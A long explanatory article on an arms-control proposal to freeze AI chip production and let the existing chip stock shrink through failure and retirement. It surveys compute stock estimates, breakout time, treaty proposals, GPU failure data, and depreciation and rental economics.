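# Freezing AI chip production and letting existing chips wear out as a way to shrink AI computing power

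## The idea of shrinking a chip stock without destroying it

A freeze on AI chip production is a proposed arms-control measure. States worried about where AI development is heading would agree to stop making specialised AI chips, or to make only a fixed amount each year, and would leave the chips already in data centres alone. Chips break and their owners retire old ones, so with few or no new chips coming in, the total should fall without anyone having to destroy working hardware. Writers on AI governance mostly mention the idea briefly, as part of larger proposals. Whether it would work depends on facts about hardware, trade and record-keeping, starting with how many chips there are.

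### The stock and who holds it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Training an AI model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers using a huge body of data. Both training a model and running it for users consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly. Nvidia sells most AI chips, which it calls GPUs (graphics processing units, a name from their use in video games). Google has its own line, the TPU (tensor processing unit), and Huawei makes the leading Chinese line, Ascend. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the big companies install hundreds of thousands of them.

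Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to compare countries. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which uses data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that dominated the market in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A state or company's compute stock is the total for all the working AI chips it holds.

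H100-equivalents measure theoretical computing power and leave out memory and the links between chips, which can matter quite a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which computing power grew 2.6-fold. A stock of new chips is therefore probably more useful than its total in H100-equivalents would imply, at least for running agents.

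At the end of 2025, the world's stock of AI chips was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. This figure follows from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's holdings at about 5 million, or about a quarter of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new. Since 2024, the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that pace held through 2026, the year would add about 33 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock above 50 million.

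This last number is calculated from Epoch's growth rates, is not an Epoch estimate, and could easily be off by a third. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Still, the number is broadly in line with other public data. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the largest AI sites amounted to about 12 million H100-equivalents in July, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power. That would imply a total of about 44 million, but the comparison is rough because the 12 million includes sites still under construction.

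By the same arithmetic, the stock is growing so fast that nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in place at the end of 2026 will be less than two years old. Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its totals, reasoning that retirements barely affect them during such fast growth. Under a freeze, only failures and retirements would change the total.

Who holds the stock depends on whether one counts owners, locations or users. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's newer count by location, in *Geopolitics of AI*, relies on customs records. It found that 72% of all computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that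 China makes itself. The American share is still rising, and 何 puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026.

The difference between the 5% and 10% figures for China probably reflects smuggled chips more than a sudden gain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Adding these to 5% of 20 million brings the Chinese share to 8 or 9%, which closes most of the gap. Neither count includes the computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

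The five leading AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) together used about 6 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to the median figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is less than a third of the world stock. Much of the rest is used to rank adverts, recommend posts or serve ordinary cloud customers. An arms-control treaty has to account for the whole stock, because a government that broke the treaty could requisition chips from any user.

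### Breakout time, detection time and unequal stocks

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons an agreement would need to reach the AI capability the agreement forbids. Detection time is how long the other parties would need to notice. Both ideas come from nuclear arms control, where breakout time usually means the time a state needs to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. An agreement gives its parties some security when detection time is clearly shorter than breakout time, because the other parties still have time to respond.

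Suppose an agreement forbids a certain kind of AI model, and training one takes 3 million H100-equivalents running for a month. Suppose also that one state holds 72% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents and its rival holds 10%, roughly the shares Epoch gives for the United States and China. The leader could train the forbidden model on its 14.4 million in about 6 days, while the rival would need about 45 days with its 2 million. If inspectors took 30 days to notice a violation, they would catch the rival with a third of the training left, but the leader would have finished more than three weeks earlier.

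These numbers are invented to show the mechanism. The 6 days is certainly too short, because nobody can spread one training run evenly over every chip in a country, and a government would need time to clear civilian work off the machines. The sevenfold ratio is more reliable than either figure. Two states can sign the same agreement and submit to the same inspections, with only one of them ending up protected.

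The rival therefore has little reason to sign unless the leader gives something up. To lengthen its breakout time to the 30 days that inspectors need, the leader would have to shed about four-fifths of its chips. The gap won't close by itself. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and possibly around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. This gap explains the interest in shrinking a stock. It also makes a freeze a bigger concession than it may look, because the leader would be giving up nearly all of the growth.

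If chips on both sides wear out at the same rate, a freeze leaves the ratio between their stocks at seven to one, while both sides' breakout times get longer.

### Freezes, caps, build-downs and destruction

Discussions of this subject tend to run several different policies together.

A production freeze bans the making of new AI chips. It doesn't shrink the existing stock at first, but it prevents a large amount of growth. Yearly additions of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 2027 alone would add more than the whole stock held at the end of 2026.

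A production cap is looser than a freeze because it allows up to a fixed quantity of new chips each year. The stock settles at the level where a year's new chips replace a year's losses, instead of shrinking towards nothing. With a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents a year and chips that last five years on average, the stock would settle near 5 million. A cap on the number of chips would miss some of the growth in computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google rose by about 65% in number but doubled in computing power, because the newer chips were faster.

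A passive build-down limits chip production and lets attrition, the loss of chips through failure or retirement, shrink the stock. The parties agree only to a freeze or cap on production and hope the stock will shrink as a result. They could comply fully with a freeze for years while the stock barely shrank.

A more direct alternative is to destroy chips. The parties agree on a number, bring that many chips to an agreed place, and destroy them while the other side watches. This shrinks the stock within weeks, regardless of how long chips last.

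### Where the idea appears

The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. For existing chips the plan is to find them, gather them into monitored facilities and keep them running on permitted work. Outside those facilities nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents together. (Sixteen H100s would need roughly a year of non-stop running at their peak speed to get through 10^24 operations, which gives a sense of how tight that limit is.)

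Under this plan, chip production would continue, with tracking to prevent the diversion of new chips. But MIRI's notes on the draft contain both parts of the idea of halting production and letting existing chips wear out. In one note, MIRI explains that the treaty is more relaxed about selling chips than about selling the machines that make them because chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many. In another, it names a ban on all new AI chips as the fallback if monitoring production and stopping smuggling proved infeasible. MIRI acknowledges that the ban would mean losing useful new chips and that inspectors would still have to watch the factories. It does not connect the two points in the notes. It uses the short life of chips to explain a trade rule, and it intends the ban to prevent diversion, with no target for how far the stock should fall.

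Production limits are more central to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, who include a member of the campaign organisation PauseAI. Its "Compute Pause Button" combines hardware that enforces limits on use, a registry that tracks chips, and legal controls, including quotas on how many chips companies may make. Most of these mechanisms come from earlier MIRI work. The registry and hardware limits would cover existing chips, and regulators would seize illicit ones. The quotas are meant to control how much computing power reaches the market, not to shrink the existing stock.

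David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wants to go much further and dismantle the supply chain. He would shut down the factories that make the most advanced chips. Instead of waiting for existing chips to age, he would have governments buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. He warns that the plan gets weaker every year as chips and the know-how to make them spread.

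Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is hard to check what a data centre is computing but easy to check that someone has destroyed a chip. The United States and China could therefore agree to each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, since it would keep the chips for safety research and ordinary business. His proposal still requires both sides to know fairly well how many chips the other has, and critics object that a small miscount can undermine a deep cut. Another objection, also directly relevant to letting chips wear out, is that even a very old GPU can do something useful, so destroying it is a real loss, whereas nuclear warheads beyond what deterrence requires have almost no civilian use.

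The last version is a variation on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The published plan lets computing power keep growing and holds back progress in algorithms. In the online discussion of the scenario, a staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on it, described a "Plan A*" that would instead heavily restrict the supply of chips, which the staff member expected to make algorithms improve much more slowly. The staff member thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. One of the scenario's authors called it one of about five plans that could compete with the published one. They discussed the supply of new computing power, but neither said how the chips already in place would leave the stock.

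The argument over Plan A* depends on how much of algorithmic progress requires computing power. One participant in the same discussion estimated that around 90% of it depends on scale. Another expected researchers to eventually find a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. If the second view is right, a smaller chip stock would delay the danger by less than its size suggests, and no amount of attrition would make up the difference. Everyone in the exchange relied mostly on judgement.

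None of these five proposals relies on existing chips wearing out. MIRI would monitor those chips, Al Ramiah and colleagues would track and limit them, Krueger and Greenblatt would remove them, and Plan A* is about chips that haven't been made yet.

### What the passive route depends on

Letting chips wear out avoids the losses that Greenblatt's plan would impose on their owners. MIRI's researchers price sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or a little over $30,000 each. At that price, destroying half of an American stock of 14.4 million H100-equivalents would mean writing off more than $200 billion of working equipment. The true figure would be lower because newer chips give more computing power for the money, but the order of magnitude is probably right. Some of those chips also secure loans, so destroying them would hurt lenders who have no part in AI development. Under a freeze, owners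 keep their chips, and hospitals, banks and search engines keep their AI services, on hardware that gets older and scarcer. The people who lose out are those who would have used the chips that nobody makes.

A production freeze shrinks the stock of AI chips only if existing chips go out of service. Companies write their chips off over four to six years, but a chip with no remaining book value can still work. Epoch thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service, and says that how long chips last is disputed.

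New chips also have to stay out, and even small leaks matter. In the 2026 figures above, 33 million H100-equivalents were made in the year and the stock was a little over 50 million. If attrition removed 6% of the stock a year, secret production at a tenth of the 2026 rate would cancel it completely. Preventing leaks is somewhat easier because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into a finished chip.

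Finally, the approach works only if no existing chips are hidden. Each party would have to list the chips it holds when the agreement starts, and today's estimates suggest that such a list might be rough. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with the median at about a third of all the computing power in the country. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports in the same trade. A complete inventory would have to account for the servers behind that difference, and some of their owners would have to admit to a crime to declare them.

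## How often AI chips break

During a freeze, owners could keep using their old chips, but some would still break. The failure rate, meaning the share of working chips that break permanently each year, therefore sets a rough minimum for how fast the stock would shrink. Published estimates range from under 0.4% to about 30% a year. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the estimates count, and direct counts of dead cards among recent AI chips are near the low end.

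### What goes wrong inside a data-centre chip

Each GPU that a data centre installs is a module. Its main part is a package that holds the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor. The package sits on a circuit board with power regulators, connectors and many small, cheap components. A fault in any of these parts can stop the whole module.

Memory errors usually flip a single bit, which built-in error correction repairs without anyone noticing. If two bits flip in the same word, it can detect the error but not repair it, and the program using that memory usually crashes. The chip then swaps the faulty row for a spare. Nvidia's A100 and H100, its main AI chips from 2020 and 2022, can each do this up to 512 times, and operators replace cards that keep failing to find a spare. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,056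 of these chips on Delta, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Per chip, the H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the A100s. The H100s have 96 GB of memory and the A100s have 40 GB, but the limit on row swaps is the same for both.

Many other faults clear after a restart. Delta's A100s logged 1,922 errors in 895 days on the direct links that chips in a server use to exchange data, and the staff considered most of these errors harmless. Small management processors on the A100s hung 3,857 times, which generally meant resetting the chip or rebooting the server.

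Heating and cooling do slower damage. The materials in a module expand by different amounts as they warm, which strains joints and connectors until one loses contact and the server can no longer detect the GPU. Training probably causes a lot of this strain, because thousands of chips speed up and pause together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3, the data centre's power draw could swing by tens of megawatts as all the chips stopped to save their progress.

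Even a chip without defects eventually wears out. Current slowly drags metal atoms along the tiny wires until a wire breaks, and the insulating layers in the transistors degrade. Heat and high voltage speed up both processes. Some defective chips keep running but give wrong answers without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that this happened once every week or two while the company trained its Gemini model. According to the study, heavy training can also expose hidden defects that factory tests missed.

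Engineers summarise this pattern with a "bathtub" curve. The failure rate is high at first as weak units die, stays low for years, then climbs as the rest wear out. Delta's records clearly show the start of the curve. The system logged a serious error every 0.15 hours on average during testing and every 1.4 hours in normal operation. An earlier analysis, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), found double-bit memory errors on six of 848 cards, mostly in the test phase, and reported that staff had probably replaced those cards. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on the training of a family of language models, likewise cites a brand-new cluster as a reason to expect faulty GPUs.

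Failure rates late in a chip's life matter most for a freeze, and the data on them are poor. Because the stock of chips is so young, most would still have low, steady failure rates if a freeze began at the end of 2026. Those rates would start to rise at about the same time, some years later.

### Counting interruptions and counting dead chips

The most quoted figures on GPU failure come from the Llama 3 paper, which reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts these into a failure rate of about 9% a year, since 220 faults on 16,384 chips is 1.3% in 54 days, or 9% over a full year. That rate is correct only if each fault permanently disabled a different chip.

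Meta was counting interruptions, and evidence from other clusters suggests that most interruptions don't destroy the chip. ByteDance's fault-recovery system detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If each failure had destroyed a GPU, ByteDance would have had to replace the entire cluster about four times in that period, yet it kept its training running 97% of the time.

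One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs in which engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. On Delta, the A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, but staff replaced only four cards.

The Llama 3 numbers still give a rough ceiling on how often GPUs fail permanently. A GPU that fails permanently during a training run stops the run, so permanent failures can hardly outnumber the interruptions that Meta blamed on GPUs. There were 268 of those, including the smaller GPU categories in Meta's table, which works out to 11% a year. Some were surely early failures, since no H100 was then much more than a year or two old.

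### Six replaced cards

The clearest count of replacements comes from Delta. In 895 days of normal operation, staff replaced four of its 448 A100s, all because they would no longer start up. In 146 days, they replaced two of its 608 H100s, both for memory faults. That is four replacements in about 1,098 card-years of service for the A100, or 0.36% a year, and two in about 243 card-years for the H100, or 0.82% a year.

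These rates are based on six dead cards, four A100s and two H100s. If failures occur at random, the A100 deaths are compatible with a true rate of about 0.1% to 0.9% a year, and the H100 deaths with 0.1% to 3%. The data therefore can't show that H100s die more often than A100s, although the memory errors are some reason to suspect it.

Delta's chips also run under gentle conditions. Liquid cooling holds them at an average of 40°C (A100) and 37°C (H100), and none ran hotter than 49°C. The A100s were busy 51% of the time and the H100s 41%. Air-cooled chips in commercial data centres usually run much hotter, and companies try to keep them busier. Delta's H100s are also an unusual version that Nvidia builds into one unit with a CPU, and Cui and colleagues think this design makes them more reliable. Finally, the count leaves out the test phase, when weak cards fail. A failure rate of a few per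 cent a year seems a reasonable guess for heavily used commercial fleets, with Delta's figures near the bottom of the plausible range and Llama 3's 9 to 11% at the top.

### Titan, Summit and other old machines

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs and went into service in late 2012. For about the first two years it had one GPU-related failure a week, where its designers had expected one a day, according to *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues. Even if each of those failures had destroyed a GPU, Titan would have lost under 0.3% of its GPUs a year, much like Delta.

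Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the worst point, Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, a rate that would have disabled about 23% of the machine in a year. Engineers from Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the manufacturer Cray traced the failures to the circuit boards; the GPU chips were fine. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the boards had a resistor without protection against sulphur. Silver sulphide built up on it until the circuit broke, even on idle cards, so long as they had power.

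Heat made Titan's card failures worse. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of the Titan records, finds that cards in the top cage survived at lower rates than cards in the bottom one. By July 2017 Oak Ridge had replaced about 9,500 cards, many of which had probably not failed yet, because Nvidia's engineers picked out the cards most likely to fail next. The reanalysis counts 19,319 cards over the machine's life, including replacements, of which 4,220 failed at least once in one of the two main ways.

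One of the highest failure rates in use also comes from Titan. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing power fails every year. It bases this on Titan's average life to failure of about 2.8 years, though it notes that the replacement cards lasted longer. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov and colleagues, 2020), the original survival study, covered a period when a bad resistor caused thousands of Titan's cards to fail. Treating Titan's average as the natural life of a GPU gives a failure rate about eighty times that of Delta's A100s. Cards in cool spots lasted far longer. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves for the coolest cage as showing that over 95% of cards still worked after three years. After six years, over 90% still worked in the best positions and over 60% in the worst.

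Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge ever bought a second set. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues describe double-bit memory errors on Summit as rare, though each one ended the job it hit. A project page by co-author Woong Shin, *GPU Memory Corruption Analysis*, puts the number of cards studied at 27,756, which is 108 more than the machine held at one time. If the extra cards were replacements, Summit lost very few, but the counts could differ for other reasons.

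Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs run at "100% utilization", and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired an A100 server. These statements show that chips can last a long time under load, but they don't give the share of chips that failed. Amazon could keep every server in service by replacing failed cards. Goedecke notes that it might have a backlog of unused A100s for that purpose.

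### The claim that chips last one to three years

A very different figure, a lifespan of three years at most, has spread through the press and into policy writing from one remark. In October 2024 an anonymous investor who posts as Tech Fund published a screenshot quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect said of chips in constant heavy use for a year or two, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most". Shilov reported this on the technology site Tom's Hardware. He said he couldn't verify who the person was, but thought the claim had merit because modern chips give off 700 watts or more.

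Other writers expressed less doubt. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeated the figure from the same source. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post for Princeton's technology policy centre, wrote that technical analyses "have converged" on one to three years, and for physical wear he cited the same architect. He also argued that better chips make old ones not worth running, but a freeze would change that. Goedecke traced the screenshot to what was probably a paid interview by Tegus, a firm that offers industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer investors' questions. He points out that insiders paid this way have a reason to sound surer than they are.

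The architect's three-year limit is probably much too low as an estimate of when a typical AI chip stops working. Delta's A100s were busy half the time for two and a half years, and fewer than 1% of them failed. Shilov's article, which reports the limit, also gives a 9% annual failure rate, at which about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. H100s have been on the market for about four years, which is already longer than the limit. The architect may have been right about something narrower, such as how long Google finds a chip worth running or how long the most heavily used chips last.

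### What nobody has measured

No published data show how often chips that run as hot as those made from 2024 to 2026 fail after their sixth year. Titan's and Summit's cards did get that old, but Summit's V100s draw about 300 watts each, compared with 700 for a standard H100 and more for its successors. The earliest H100s will turn six in late 2028, and most of the 2026 stock won't until 2031 or 2032. Anyone who designs a freeze before then has to guess the failure rate at the ages when most of the physical attrition would happen.

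The guess could be wrong in either direction. Titan's cards looked reliable for more than two years before thousands of them started failing, so a failure rate measured in 2014 would have missed the problem. A similar flaw in one year's output of a popular chip could remove a large part of the world's stock within two or three years, and a treaty couldn't count on that. But if liquid cooling keeps new chips as cool as Delta's, they may last longer than older ones. Large cloud companies presumably know how many cards they replace each year, and a treaty that relies on chips wearing out could reasonably require them to share those records.

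### Making chips last when no new ones are coming

The failure rates above come from operators who could buy new chips, and most had little reason to make old ones last. Under a freeze, owners would have good reason to, and they have several ways to do it.

The most direct way to make chips last longer is to run them cooler. Engineers estimate how long a chip's wires will last with Black's equation, in which expected life is proportional to j⁻ⁿ·e^(E/kT). Here j is the current density, n is usually between 1 and 2, T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is an activation energy that depends on the metal. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a value chosen for illustration, cooling a chip from 80°C to 70°C roughly doubles the expected life of its wires.

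Lower clock speeds reduce both heat and current. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. If voltage fell in proportion to clock speed, a 20% cut in speed would roughly halve the power, although real savings are smaller. Shilov notes that operators could already extend the lives of their GPUs by using them less, but that this would slow the return on their money. Under a production freeze, they would have more reason to do it because they couldn't buy new chips.

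Slower clocks reduce the computing power in use right away, but an owner could turn them back up in minutes. A rival worried about breakout from a treaty would therefore have to count these chips at full speed, and more of them would still be working than if they had never been slowed.

Operators can also work around failing chips. When Titan's cards were failing, Zimmer and colleagues reordered the list from which the scheduler picked nodes, so that large, important jobs ran mostly on newer cards and small jobs on older ones. In simulations this gave the large jobs 33% more hours on reliable GPUs, and Oak Ridge used the method from July 2017. Operators can also keep spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025), on training an open language model, describes four spares kept alongside 60 working servers. Cui and colleagues estimate that a month-long job using all 608 of Delta's H100s would need about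 5% extra, or 31 chips, to stay available 99.9% of the time.

A pool of spare chips keeps big jobs running as chips fail, but it doesn't slow the failures, since the spares are already part of the stock. Spares that stay switched off should age more slowly. On the Titan supercomputer, even idle cards corroded because they had power.

### Why the rules on spare parts matter

Repair could cut permanent losses considerably. On Titan, when a resistor that probably cost pennies failed, Oak Ridge replaced the whole module because the resistor was hard to replace. If Oak Ridge had been unable to get new modules, a workshop that replaced resistors would have been worth setting up. Technicians could also repair some dead modules with parts from others. If 2% of chips failed each year, half from memory or processor faults and half from faults elsewhere on the board, fixing all the board faults this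 way would cut the permanent loss to 1%.

A freeze agreement therefore has to say which parts factories may still make. A workable rule might allow resistors, power regulators, connectors and cooling parts, and ban new processors, new HBM stacks and the packaging that joins them. Memory faults would then nearly always be permanent, because replacing an HBM stack takes the kind of equipment found in packaging plants. Both of the H100s that Delta replaced had failed in memory, so this rule would prevent repairs for a probably important cause of failure, though two cards are a small sample.

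A freeze would be far looser if owners could replace each dead chip with a new one. Oak Ridge kept its Titan supercomputer running until 2019 partly because someone found or made thousands more K20X cards after Nvidia had stopped producing them. If a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents lost 2% a year, this rule would let factories make a million H100-equivalents every year without the stock shrinking. If the agreement counted chips instead of computing power, owners could replace dead H100s with much faster models, and total computing power would grow.

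## Why working chips are retired, and why a freeze would change that

Most AI chips leave service while they still work. Their owners replace them because newer chips do more with the same electricity, floor space and staff. Oak Ridge retired its Titan supercomputer for this reason in 2019. Goedecke notes that the lab could have kept it running but got more for its money and effort from newer hardware. How long chips stay in service therefore depends heavily on what their owners could buy instead, and a production freeze would limit those options.

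### When it pays to unplug a chip

An owner gains by keeping a chip as long as

V > C + A

where V is the value of the chip's output per hour, C is what it costs to run for an hour, and A is what its power and space would earn with a newer chip, after paying to buy and run the newer one. If the owner has power and space to spare, A is zero, because a new chip can go in beside the old one.

A six-year-old A100 chip still rents for roughly two and a half to four times what it costs to run. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for one in 2020, according to *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026), and by September 2026 A100s rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli estimates the running cost at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and the rest pays for space in a data centre. This estimate leaves out staff and somewhat understates the cost of idle time. If customers rent the chip 70% of the time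 and the space costs the same when the chip is idle, each rented hour costs about $0.57, which is still well below the rent.

When a data centre has no spare power, its owner can earn more by replacing chips that are still profitable. In Goedecke's rough comparison, a B100, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws twice the power of an A100 and does five times the work. As an illustration, two A100s renting at $1.30 an hour each would clear $1.80 an hour after running costs. One B100 in their place, selling its work at the same price, would bring in $6.50 an hour and clear $5.70. Buying the B100 for $40,000 and keeping it 70% busy for three years costs about $2.20 per busy hour, which leaves $3.50, nearly twice what the two A100s clear.

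Newer chips have a much smaller advantage in actual rents than that. An A100 draws up to 400 watts and an H100 up to 700. Per kilowatt of chip power, A100s rent for between $2.55 and $3.95 an hour, and the H100, at its September 2026 spot price of $2.75, rents for $3.93. An owner who replaced A100s with H100s would collect at most about 50% more rent from the same power, and would first have to buy the H100s.

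A100 rents have fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach $0.40 in another five to seven years, when the oldest A100s would be 11 to 13 years old. Accounting for idle hours brings the date forward by about two years. This assumes that newer chips keep coming and pushing down rents on older ones.

### How long the large clouds have kept old chips

Google Cloud retired its last machines with Nvidia's P100 on 21 September 2026, which Zeoli counts as about nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, after eight years. Both clouds retired the K80 after about seven years. Zeoli says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

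Seven to nine years probably underestimates how long those chips could have been useful. Those periods end when a cloud company stopped offering a product, and the company may then have sold the cards or moved them to internal work. The owners also stopped offering all three while they could buy far better replacements, so A was large.

Matt Garman, Amazon's cloud chief, said in February 2026 that his company had never retired an A100 server. Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026), a machine-written interview report, adds that he made an exception for servers that fail. He also said some customers can't move to Blackwell chips because their scientific calculations need more numerical precision than those chips offer. A lower price would not make Blackwell chips suitable for those customers. But the A100 was less than six years old when Garman spoke, and the K80, P100 and V100 all lasted longer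 than that.

### What four to six years measures

The usual estimate that AI chips last four to six years comes from company accounts. A company that buys $1 billion of servers spreads the cost over an accounting life, recording an expense of about $167 million a year over six years or $200 million a year over five. A longer accounting life raises reported profit in the early years but doesn't affect how long the servers work.

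*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the useful lives that the big buyers gave in their latest annual reports. All of them group GPUs with other servers, so one figure covers both machines that train AI models and machines that serve web pages.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, five for some | Five to six in 2024; some back to five in 2025 |
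| Microsoft | Two to six years | Four to six in fiscal 2023 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Generally six years | Four to six in 2023 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Most raised to 5.5 in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Five to six in 2023 |

CoreWeave is the largest of the specialist firms that rent out GPUs. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous online review, reports that others assume a useful life of four to five years, but it is weaker evidence than the annual reports. The date of Microsoft's change comes from the research firm Hudson Labs.

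Until a few years ago most of these companies depreciated their equipment over three or four years. Alphabet and Meta (2025) both said, with little further detail, that they lengthened the lives after reviewing how long their equipment stays useful. Meta's change took effect on 1 January 2025 and cut its depreciation expense for that year by $2.92 billion. On the same day, Amazon shortened the life of some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to its expense for the year. According to Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. Cooper doesn't say what the equipment was.

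Amazon and Meta could both have been right. Cooper explains that accounting rules define an asset's useful life as the period over which the company expects to use it. A company that plans to replace its servers every five years should use five years, and one that plans to keep the same model longer should use a higher number. A company can also easily change this figure without changing the asset. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, from PYMNTS, reports that Microsoft lengthened the accounting life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years in July 2026.

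Owners made these forecasts when they could count on better chips every year or two, and a freeze would change that. If that led Amazon to plan on running its servers for ten years, the same rules would point it towards a ten-year accounting life. Using today's six-year figure to model a frozen stock means assuming that owners would keep retiring chips on schedule even though they couldn't buy new ones.

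Managers also have a reason to keep a chip after it is fully depreciated, because the company no longer subtracts depreciation from what the chip earns. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 will earn about $12,000 in its sixth year after running costs. The company subtracts $6,667 of depreciation and reports a profit of about $5,300. If the rent held for a seventh year, the reported profit would be about $12,000.

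### Burry against Nvidia

In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short* for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, called the use of longer depreciation periods "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, Burry argues that because Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, each generation loses its economic value sooner than the accounts allow for, so companies report higher profits now and lower profits later.

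Nvidia replied that a chip no longer suited to training leading models can run finished models for users, and later do general scientific computing. It also says the second-hand market is strong enough to support the chips' resale value.

Kshirsagar made the best case against this reply in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. He argued that old chips have few buyers compared with the number of chips Nvidia sells, that each new generation lowers the price of the previous one, and that a data centre short of power will drop old chips once newer ones earn several times as much per kilowatt. He noted that by December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of more than $8, and an A100 for about $1.35. He concluded that these rents were little more than the cost of running the chips.

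Kshirsagar's A100 figure is more than three times Zeoli's running cost, so either they count very different costs or Kshirsagar was wrong about the margin. He was also writing near the bottom of the market. Rents for H100s rose in 2026, and the A100's $1.35 is still about the middle of its range.

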